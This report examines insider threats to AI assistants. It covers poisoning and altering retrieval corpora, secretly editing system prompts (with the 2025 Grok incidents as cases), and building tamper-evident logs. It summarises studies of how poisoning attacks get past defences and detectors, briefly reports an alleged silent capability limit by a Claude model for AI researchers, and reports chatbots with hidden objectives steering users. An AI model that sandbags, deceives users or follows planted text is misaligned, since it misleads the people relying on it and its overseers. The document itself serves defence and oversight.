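These models mostly follow the text they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed the supplied text 94.6 per cent of the time, even on facts it had learned well in training. Gemini followed it only 11.8 per cent of the time when instructed to rely on what it had learned in training. A bank can't use that instruction, because the model never learned the bank's current charges.

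The success rates are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any response that contained the wrong answer, even one that mentioned it only to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured the difference on a small Llama model with one planted passage. The wrong answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses, but a second model, used as a judge, classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as unclear.

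Zhurekbay and colleagues also tried five defences that act after the bad document is in the corpus. The table gives the range of success rates for three of them across all five attacks and three question sets.

| Model | No defence | Instructions to be sceptical | Answer from each group of passages separately, then vote | Check passages against the model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41–94% | 45–92% | 14–39% | 19–86% |
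| GPT-5-mini | 37–90% | 15–45% | 4–29% | 31–77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–99% | 13–37% | 8–37% | 4–12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29–91% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The last defence looks excellent on GPT-5.2, but the test questions were general knowledge, which a strong model can check from memory. It would presumably do much worse on a record such as a mortgage charge, which the model couldn't check that way. Sceptical instructions can also backfire. When Dahal and Xiong told their Llama model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, it endorsed the planted answer more often, with the rate rising from 35 to 61 per cent on the same questions.

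Defences also tend to look better before anyone tries to beat them. Mohanty and colleagues built a three-layer defence that screens incoming documents, re-ranks retrieved passages by trust, and takes a vote among models from three vendors. It cut the success rate of the original *PoisonedRAG* attack from 79 per cent to 1 per cent. Then they changed only the formatting of the planted documents, and all 500 got past the screen. The reformatted attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent with no defence. The vote didn't help because all three models received the same bad passages, and their answers agreed most when the attack worked best. This result is a reason for caution about newer defences such as *ShieldRAG* (2026), which reports competitive results against mixtures of attacks on three question sets.

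### How an insider differs

The attackers in these experiments can only add documents. Zhurekbay and colleagues allow theirs one insertion and no other access. An employee who maintains the corpus can open the passage that already answers the question and change it. The employee doesn't have to guess what will rank highly, and no correct passage is left to compete with the false one.

Defences that depend on good passages outnumbering bad ones are weaker when a corpus states a fact in only one place. On the Natural Questions dataset, the later layers of Mohanty and colleagues' defence were reliable only while planted text made up less than about 21 per cent of what the model read. If a bank states a charge in one place, an insider who edits that passage controls everything the model reads about it.

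*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) comes closest to testing this. Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, the IRS, and generated 430 altered figures of the kind an authorised insider might introduce: increases of $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, and cuts of about 3 per cent to imitate last year's figures. A detector that looked for changes in the passages' vectors missed 351 of the 430 alterations. In a separate test, changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left a passage with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original.

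Patil's explanation is that many embedding models average the vectors of the individual words. If t words out of n change, and no single word's vector can move by more than B, the average moves by at most (t/n) × B. Changing one figure in a 200-word passage moves the average by at most 0.5% of B, whether the figure rises by $1 or $50,000. The proof assumes that the other words' vectors stay fixed, but in modern embedding models each word's vector depends on its neighbours. The measurements still support the conclusion.

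Patil's own system extracts the figures from each passage and compares them with the same figures elsewhere in the corpus. It caught all 430 changes, but Patil had changed only figures that appeared in at least two places. Only 86 of the 199 distinct figures did, so the system would have had little to compare for more than half of them. When Patil tried to evade the system by writing amounts in unusual ways, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded.

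*MemSentry* (2026) simulated an insider who writes to an AI agent's stored memory, which works much like a retrieval corpus. As the researchers widened the insider's permissions, the filter screening the changes accepted more of them. It never blocked one automatically, because its risk score was lower for more trustworthy authors and a verified insider had the highest trust rating. It could still refer dangerous changes to a human. With full permissions, the best of four detectors referred 91 per cent of the cases that needed review, and the worst referred 3 per cent.

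None of these studies tests an authorised employee who deletes a passage, but some researchers remove passages to see whether a model detects the gap. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three small models the same questions with the right passage either missing or altered, and told them to decline if they lacked enough information. The models answered at most 1 per cent of the questions when the passage was missing and 41.6 per cent when it was altered. The instruction covered only insufficient information, and an altered passage still supplies enough information to answer.

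Larger systems handle missing information less consistently. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three sets. A standard system then declined to answer 77 per cent of the questions and answered 13 per cent wrongly, while an improved system declined 83 per cent and answered 8 per cent wrongly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial products and found that Gemini declined 4 of 3,000 questions, while two rivals declined much more often.

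Retrieving incomplete information may be worse than retrieving none. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2 per cent with no passages to 66.1 per cent with insufficient ones. Deleting one clause and leaving its neighbours, as in the mortgage example, is therefore probably the most harmful kind of deletion. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents in a similar way, hiding a single safety-relevant fact and leaving everything else true.

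An insider can also do harm with genuine documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform policy had changed. One outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without help. An employee who restores last year's version gets a similar effect, and a checker who looks for the text in an official publication will find it. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) studies documents whose statements are all true but chosen to favour one side. A bank's sales manager could fill the corpus with accurate praise for the bank's most profitable mortgage.

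All of this evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered copies of documents, not from employees altering working systems. The false gang cards in Los Angeles, if prosecutors were right, are a real case of staff corrupting a reference database, but officers read that database directly, without a language model. Patil cites a US Government Accountability Office count of 89 public-facing services of this kind at 28 federal agencies, so the stakes are already considerable.

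### Controls and how they fail

Everyone who uses the assistant needs to read the corpus, at least indirectly, but very few need to write to it. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, warns that employees in many organisations may have unrestricted access to every stored document, and that changing a document's tags can be enough to make it unavailable or rank it wrongly. It recommends limiting edit rights by role.

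Many systems copy their corpus automatically from another source, such as a staff wiki, and such limits often don't cover that source. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) concerns a system that advises engineers on outages from written repair instructions, and it considers an attacker who edits the wiki without ever touching the machine that runs the model. An engineer who follows the altered advice could run a command that destroys data. A bank that locks its search index but leaves the wiki open has restricted very little, so its list of people with write access has to include everyone who can edit any source that feeds the index.

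A second person should also approve each change. The approver has to read the text that the model will read, which may differ from the text on the screen. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report with a false security certification that the normal view hides but the extraction software picks up. In another example, the software skips the part of a manual that contains a pressure limit. The approver should therefore compare the extracted text from before and after the change, and check any altered figure against a document that the editor didn't write.

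Approval systems also tend to check only incoming items, so deletions and changes to tags and dates need their own rules. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) proposes limiting how far new items can influence answers until they pass a check. The method sensibly doesn't accept an item just because it comes from a trusted source. But it assumes that nobody tampers with the checking system or its records, so the people who run that system shouldn't also edit the corpus.

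Version history lets an organisation undo a bad change and work out whom it affected. Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank customer who follows an assistant's advice and later learns that the mortgage was unsuitable. The bank then has to reconstruct which settings were in use that day. It would also need to know which passages were in the corpus and who approved each one. Keeping removed text matters too. *MutMem* (2026) keeps the passages its detector flags, with their signed history, because deleting them would destroy evidence that an auditor needs.

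Version history in the document store doesn't guarantee that the index matches the store. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed content from a confidential document that its owner had supposedly deleted. Regularly rebuilding the index from approved documents would remove such leftovers and any changes someone made directly to the index. Anyone who can roll back a document can also restore outdated text, so a rollback needs the same approval as an edit. Dating documents doesn't solve this, because the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested mostly ignored the dates. Given an explicit statement of when the old guidance stopped applying, one large model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and another in at least 47. An organisation can include such a statement in the passage itself.

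Showing customers the source of each answer helps if they have something to compare it with, such as their own mortgage contract. Otherwise it may mislead them further, because a link to the altered passage makes the wrong answer look well supported. If an insider has deleted a passage, there is no source to show for it, and every sentence the customer reads may be correct.

The last control is to rerun a fixed set of questions after every change and compare the answers with approved ones. This would catch the altered 3 per cent charge if one of the questions asked about it. But 200 questions that each depend on a different passage would cover only about 7 per cent of a corpus the size of Patil's, and an insider who has seen the questions can alter passages they don't cover.

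A better test would choose its questions based on what changed. Software could take the past month's real customer questions, run the retrieval step on the corpus before and after the edit, and list every question for which the top passages or their text differed. In the mortgage example, the passages for the early repayment question would change from A, B and C to A, C and D, and a reviewer would see that B was missing. Because this needs no language model, it takes little compute and gives the same result each time. It would flag a great many questions on the day the bank changes all its rates, which would be the best day for an insider to hide an edit. A reviewer could shorten the list by setting aside passages whose new figures match the official rate sheet. The people who maintain that sheet and the approved answers must not be able to edit the corpus, because an insider who controls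 both could change the figure in each and pass the test.

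## Controlling changes to a system prompt

The system prompt goes to the model in every conversation, so one added sentence can change the answers everyone gets, whatever they ask about. A retrieval system passes a document to the model only when someone asks about its subject.

### How the prompt reaches the model

Each time a user sends a message, software combines the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any retrieved passages and the new message into one text, with markers showing where each part came from. The model reads this text and writes what comes next. Developers train their models to give some parts priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces a typical ranking, in which the system prompt comes first, the user's message second, and text from web pages and other tools last. If a bank's system prompt says to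 recommend only the bank's own mortgages, the model should still recommend one of those to a customer who asks for the best deal on the market.

The operator's instructions are often one of several layers. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) explain in *Prompt Governance?* that the model's developer writes some instructions, the company that builds a product on the model adds more, and neither can fully see the other's. Resellers may also add their own. *AgentProv* (2026) scanned 75 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and found that 44 per cent departed from the model's official input format, some by inserting hidden system prompts.

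An edit to a system prompt can be hard to spot because the prompt can be long. The nine official Anthropic prompts in the collection that Neumann, Pi and Singh studied averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words.

Most companies keep their prompts secret, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. This is reasonable, since a published prompt can help people get round its safety rules and lets competitors copy the work. But if the bank's prompt includes such an instruction, customers can't find out about the sales manager's line by asking the assistant. They will probably blame the model for any odd advice.

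### What hidden instructions do to the answers

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fact has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user was, for example, a Christian or a socialist, either in the system prompt or in the user's own message. They then asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1.

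For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that different audiences received. The average gap was wider when the fact about the user was in the system prompt rather than the user's message, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o. The effect was smaller in each company's cheaper model, and GPT-4o mini showed practically none. Claude described centrists as people who prop up economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a bland summary of their views when the user's message did so.

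The same paper had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as an organ transplant list. The user's identity was irrelevant to the cases but still changed the rankings. For most models, it changed them more when it was in the system prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third transplant patients when the system prompt described the user as Black.

The New York Times examined a case in which, unlike in that experiment, somebody was trying to slant the answers. The case involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. (xAI now trades as SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).) The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under the successive prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved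 to the right. A business version of Grok without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

Editing a system prompt gives crude control over a model's answers. About a third of Grok's answers moved left, according to the Times passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. The day after the Times's last test, Musk complained that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" and blamed the underlying model, in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces.

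A slanted assistant can also change its users' minds. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a writing assistant set up to favour one view shifted what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites another experiment, in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. Nobody had told the chatbots which tactics to use, so the bank's sales manager wouldn't need to be skilled at propaganda.

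### Grok in 2025

In February 2025, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the company removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He said that an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk was not involved.

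Babuschkin also said the system was working as it should. He was right that users caught the line because they could read it. But by his own account, one employee had changed Grok's answers for everyone without a second person's approval. He did not name the employee, and the posts Nolan quotes don't show how long the line had been live.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists some of these questions, including one about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users noticed, and the replies continued for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised edit to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning,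 circumventing the company's review process for prompt changes.

xAI timed the edit closely, so it presumably knows which account made it. But it did not name the person, publish the edited text, explain how the person bypassed the review, or say what happened to them. Outsiders therefore have only xAI's word that the edit was unauthorised. Grok posted that "some rogue employee" was to blame and that the culprit was probably not Musk. These posts are not evidence of who made the edit, because a model receives the text of its prompt but no record of who wrote it.

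xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

All three were supposed to be in place by July. Over the weekend after 4 July, xAI added published instructions telling Grok to treat media viewpoints as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported users' complaints about the change. The same day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes about a stranger's surname. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that Tuesday and Grok stopped posting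 text replies.

xAI gave two versions of who noticed. Its first statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), thanked X's users for helping it find problems quickly. Its longer explanation, late that Friday, said that xAI itself had observed the replies on the Tuesday morning and started investigating.

The longer explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), attributed the behavior to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which put outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. Engineers tested the lines separately and blamed three of them, including one that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to write extremist replies in threads of extremist posts.

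Reporters had mostly blamed the line xAI had published that weekend, but that line and the code update may both have contributed. The change history that Neumann, Pi and Singh reproduce shows that xAI added a milder version of the line on 12 July, so it evidently didn't regard the line as the main problem. Engadget quotes nothing from xAI's explanation about who approved the code update or why a round-the-clock monitoring team let the replies continue into the afternoon.

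Later accounts sometimes confuse the May and July incidents. In their introduction, Neumann, Pi and Singh attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for the May incident. xAI described the July change as an update that went wrong, so no rule about unauthorised edits would have stopped it.

### Later incidents

No later public case closely matches the May 2025 incident, in which an employee secretly edited a major chatbot's prompt. This may be because controls have improved or because most companies' prompts are still hidden from the public. In August 2026, Grok made false accusations against Musk. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports an explanation suggesting that text from outside the company caused the accusations.

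Other disputes concern companies' own decisions. In June 2026, Fortune reported that critics accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because its Claude Fable 5 model silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. In November, two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies, alleging that they built a "spicy mode" into Grok to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Neither report establishes that a system prompt was involved.

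### Review, testing and staged release

xAI already had a review process in May 2025, and somebody got round it. A rule that staff must ask for a review achieves little if an engineer's account can still write to the live prompt. The server should refuse to load any prompt that lacks a second person's approval, and the people who can switch that check off shouldn't be able to write prompts.

In the July failure, a code update put old, harmful sentences back into use, and someone reviewing only the changed lines of code could easily have approved the update. The reviewer needs to see the complete prompt as the model will receive it, before and after the change, just as the approver of a retrieval document needs the extracted text.

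Even a careful reader may not be able to tell what a line in a system prompt will do. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow system prompts. They warn that regulators who rely on a prompt's wording risk a "false sense of control".

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a mild example from April 2026. The company added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to limit the length of replies, after several weeks of testing had shown no problem. Users complained about quality, and a broader set of tests then found a 3 per cent drop on one measure. Anthropic removed the line after four days. It now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to see what each does.

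A test only detects changes in what it measures, so a test of programming ability wouldn't detect a system prompt line that favours one mortgage. To find such a line, the bank would have to give the assistant the same customer profiles before and after each edit and compare how often it recommends each product.

Anthropic also plans to release riskier changes gradually, so that a bad one reaches fewer people before somebody notices. This works better against accidents than against malice, because an insider could write an instruction that applies only after a certain date, or only to customers over seventy, and a short trial on a small share of users would probably miss it. Partial releases can also make a fault harder to recognise. Anthropic made three changes that spring that affected different users at different times, and at first it struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation.

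### Watching the answers

A monitoring team will notice praise for Hitler but is much less likely to notice slightly worse mortgage advice, because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

A statistical test can do better, and outsiders can run it. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted one that works as follows:

1. Ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions many times and save the answers.
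2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Turn every answer into a vector, average each batch, and compute the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches at random, recompute the similarity, and repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled batches are at least as far apart as the real ones. If this happens less than 5 per cent of the time, report a change.

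In the trials, about a quarter to two-fifths of the comparisons used an unchanged prompt, to check for false alarms. The test was right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the kind of slant. With the real Grok 4 prompt, it detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases.

With a 5 per cent threshold, someone who tests 20 topics every day should expect about one false alarm a day. The method also assumes that the model stays the same, but companies update their models often. Harmless prompt edits can also cause alarms. *AgentProv* found that a system message consisting of a single space tripped a related test on three of five models. Detecting a change doesn't reveal who made it or whether anyone approved it. Still, the method is probably the best tool available to an outsider who can't see the prompt.

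### Whether the published prompt is the one running

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders review it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their main chatbots, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. xAI deserves some credit, because much of what is known about its edits comes from its own openness. Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024 and logs changes to them, but only for its website and mobile apps. The institute also notes a report that the published text left out the model's tool descriptions.

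A published prompt shows only what a company says it runs. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a sentence about not being afraid "to offend people who are politically correct". That sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts, although xAI had promised two months earlier to publish every change. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the omission and urged xAI, which was updating the public copy by hand, to update it automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt (Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*).

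The evidence since then is better, though incomplete. The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that xAI was regularly releasing the full text. *Just Ask* (2026) got Grok 4.1 Fast to reveal its prompt and measured its similarity in meaning to the published one at 0.89, which suggests the public copy was broadly current. But Patil's altered tax figures, in the previous section, hardly changed a similarity score of this kind, so 0.89 can't rule out one extra sentence. Willison found that when xAI later released the code of its programming tool, including the prompts, it made a single upload with no earlier versions.

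Technical attestation could settle the question. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't alter unnoticed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. When a program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the program changes. The program answers the user's question x with r and computes a second fingerprint, Hash(x, r). The hardware signs both fingerprints. The user then checks the signature, compares the first fingerprint with that of the published program, and recomputes the second from the question and answer.

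Jin and colleagues used this to prove that a safety filter had run. They simulated tampering with the filter's code 10 times, and with the signed document and the answer 100 times each. The checks caught every attempt. The system was 34 per cent slower on average, and it needed a larger server that cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent.

In their design, however, the operator's prompt is a secret input that the signed document doesn't identify, so the operator could replace the prompt and the proof would still pass. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which aims to prove which model produced an answer, also doesn't reveal hidden prompts.

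The attestation document would have to include the prompt's fingerprint to prove which prompt ran. Anyone could then check that fingerprint against the published text. The attested program would also have to include the code that assembles the prompt, because xAI's old instructions came back in through that code. A company could keep its wording secret by publishing only the fingerprint. Outsiders would then see each time the prompt changed but not what changed, and an auditor with the text could later check it against the fingerprint.

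*The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, with a signed, tamper-evident record of each change, for other hidden settings that shape answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) judges that companies could meet a legal requirement for attested processing within two to three years, and says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents that it offers this. Users would still have to trust the hardware maker or the cloud company that runs the hardware.

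### Edits the owner wants

Change control checks whether an edit has the required approval, and an edit ordered by the owner has it. A user once asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a concern of his own, according to WBUR (2025). A two-person rule would only have added a second employee's signature, much as it would have for the watchlist at Madison Square Garden.

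The two kinds of edit can be hard to tell apart. According to xAI, the employee who made the February 2025 edit had no permission, but the edit protected the owner's reputation, and the employee thought it would help. The May edit pushed a claim about South Africa that Musk himself had promoted. No published evidence shows that he had a part in either edit. But staff who can guess what the owner wants may act without an order, and a company that investigates such an edit has an interest in calling it the work of one person.

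xAI could reasonably reply that an owner may give a chatbot a point of view, as newspaper proprietors have always done with their papers. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, though, and xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral. Publishing the prompt, attesting to it and testing the answers from outside would at least let users see the slant, whoever ordered it.

Policymakers have begun to ask for some of these controls. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models submit the system prompt in a report. But the code doesn't require them to number versions or log changes, as Neumann, Sargeant and Singh point out, so the copy on file can soon be out of date. An American executive order of July 2025 goes further on political bias, barring developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers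 unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only models that federal agencies buy, and developers can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt but don't have to.

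## Building a log that shows whether it has been altered

The approvals and version histories described in the last three sections are useful only if the record of them survives. The people with the most reason to alter that record often have access to it, so the log needs to be tamper-evident.

### What to record

For every edit and search, the log needs to record the person, the time, the reason and the approver. It also needs to record the old and new values, which depend on the action.

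| Act | Old and new value | Reason | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchlist edit | The whole entry before and after, with photograph or plate, category and expiry date | Number of the warrant, court order or crime, which the software checks at its source | A second officer, at least for entries without a warrant or court order |
| Corpus edit | The extracted text before and after, with its tags and dates | The document behind the change, such as a new rate sheet | Someone who doesn't maintain the corpus |
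| Prompt edit | The complete prompt as the model receives it, before and after | The purpose of the change and the test results | A second engineer, and a compliance officer where the prompt gives advice |
| Search | The query and the records it returned, since nothing changes | Case number | Usually nobody |

Each entry should name the person who acted, because an investigator can't identify them from an account called "admin" or "front desk". The time should come from the server, because users can change the clock on their own machines. Logs often omit the old value, so a line reading "entry 4471 deleted" shows that somebody removed a person from the list but not which person. The log should also record changes to permissions and match thresholds.

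Ojewale and colleagues propose a common log format for language model systems that would also suit watchlists. Each entry has an identifier, a time, an actor, an event type and a free-form field for details. Approvals are separate entries, with the approver's reasons and references to supporting documents. Software can then enforce a rule such as "no deployment without an earlier approval" by searching the log. They also suggest logging each export of the log to record who has inspected it.

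A full log of watchlist edits would itself be a secret list of people, and it would outlast the list that the police are supposed to delete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses this by splitting each entry in two. The log keeps a short record with a hash of the contents, and the contents are stored elsewhere, each item encrypted with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand gets only the keys for those three.

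Someone who has only the hash can still work out a number plate. Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters, so there are at most about 1.2 billion of them. A computer with a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match. The software therefore has to add a long random number to the contents before hashing them, and store that number with the encrypted copy.

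### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Under the rule, which the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Paragraph 3 adds a minimum for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition. The log must cover:

- when each use started and ended
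- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The last item covers the officer who looks at an alert. Nothing on the list covers the officer who chose the names.

It is unclear whether the duty to log the database covers edits, because the wording seems to allow a manufacturer to record either a file name or a hash of the whole list. A file name such as "wanted persons" would stay the same after an officer added his ex-wife. A hash would change with every edit but wouldn't reveal who made it.

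Paragraph 2 is wider and covers events relevant to finding risks, monitoring the system in use, and spotting a "substantial modification". The modification wording is not much help, because the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan when it first assessed the system, and everybody expects a watchlist to change. The wording on risks supports a stronger argument, since the Act counts harm to fundamental rights as a risk, and a person whom an officer lists out of spite suffers that harm. The best reading is probably that paragraph 3 doesn't require a record of edits, but paragraph 2 gives a regulator a decent argument for one.

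A technical standard may settle the question. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from one of Europe's official standards bodies, has a separate clause on the reference database. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs whether a system stayed within its intended purpose, which is hard to do for a watchlist without knowing who was on it. It also requires operators to keep logs of irreversible harm until somebody could identify that harm. According to a summary by VDE, a German engineering association, a logging standard for Article 12 has three triggers for an entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. To be logged, a list edit made at a desk the night before a deployment would have to count as routine operation or human intervention, and a manufacturer could argue that it is neither.

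None of this applies yet. The 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, sets 2 December 2027 as the starting date for biometric identification and the other uses in the Act's Annex III. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists late standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026 only the quality management standard had appeared, and CEN expects to publish its logging standard in May 2027.

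Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European police force could therefore use its current face matcher for more than three years without these logs, and this Act wouldn't stop a supermarket from using its own without them indefinitely. The Act doesn't bind police in Britain or the United States, and paragraph 3 doesn't cover plate readers because they don't process biometric data.

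### From a plain file to a hash chain

The simplest log is a text file to which the software adds a line for each event. Anyone who can edit the file can change or remove a line, and the rest of the file will look normal.

A hash chain links each line to the ones before it. The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same result. The software stores with each entry e the hash of that entry combined with the previous hash:

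h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), and so on.

Suppose entry 2 records that a deputy added an actress's plate to the hot list, and the log has since reached entry 1,000. If the deputy changes the plate in entry 2, the entry no longer matches h₂. If he recalculates h₂ to match, h₃ is wrong, and so on through h₁₀₀₀. A checker who recalculates the chain from the start will find the first mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small program that does this.

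However, if the deputy can write to the whole file, he can recalculate all 999 hashes in well under a second, and the altered chain will pass the check. The log is protected only if somebody else has a copy of h₁₀₀₀, which is short enough to send in a text message. If he can't alter that copy, he can't change any of the first 1,000 entries unnoticed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on a log for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two, and added one layer of protection at a time. The table shows the share of attempts each version detected.

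| Type of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain, with entries sealed in batches | The same, with a fingerprint of each batch published elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substituting a different history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed the edit and the deletion at the last position because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The bottom row matters most for insiders. If someone rewrites the whole log and recalculates every hash, the result is consistent with itself, so no check inside the log can detect the change. With only ten attempts of each type, the percentages demonstrate that the logic works but provide little evidence about other kinds of attack.

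### Keys that the machine destroys

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, proposes a further protection for the entries a machine logs before an attacker takes it over.

The machine starts with a secret key, A₁, and a trusted computer elsewhere keeps a copy. For the first entry, the machine uses A₁ to calculate an authentication code, which nobody can produce without the key. It then hashes A₁ to get A₂, overwrites A₁, and uses A₂ for the second entry, changing the key in the same way after each entry. Since nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives just before entry 1,000 finds A₁₀₀₀ but can't recover any earlier key, and so can't forge codes for entries 1 to 999. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted computer can derive every key from A₁ and check the whole log.

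The intruder can still write anything from entry 1,000 onwards. He can also cut entries off the end, unless the trusted computer has a record of how long the log should be. A more ordinary weakness with insiders is that the administrator who set up the machine may have kept a copy of A₁, so somebody outside the administrator's team should create A₁.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for outsiders to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the operator may have to hand over a very large part of it. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the 1970s, makes the proof short. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. With eight entries it looks like this:

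```
                    root
             /                \
        H1234                  H5678
       /     \                /     \
    H12       H34          H56       H78
   /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
  L1   L2   L3   L4      L5   L6   L7   L8
```

L3 is the hash of entry 3, H34 is the hash of L3 and L4 together, and so on up. Suppose an inspector has a trusted copy of the root and wants to know whether entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies the entry and three hashes: L4, H12 and H5678. The inspector then:

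1. hashes entry 3 to get L3
2. hashes L3 with L4 to get H34
3. hashes H12 with H34 to get H1234
4. hashes H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root

If they match, entry 3 is in the log exactly as shown. The inspector hasn't seen the other seven entries, which may concern other people. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a million entries needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

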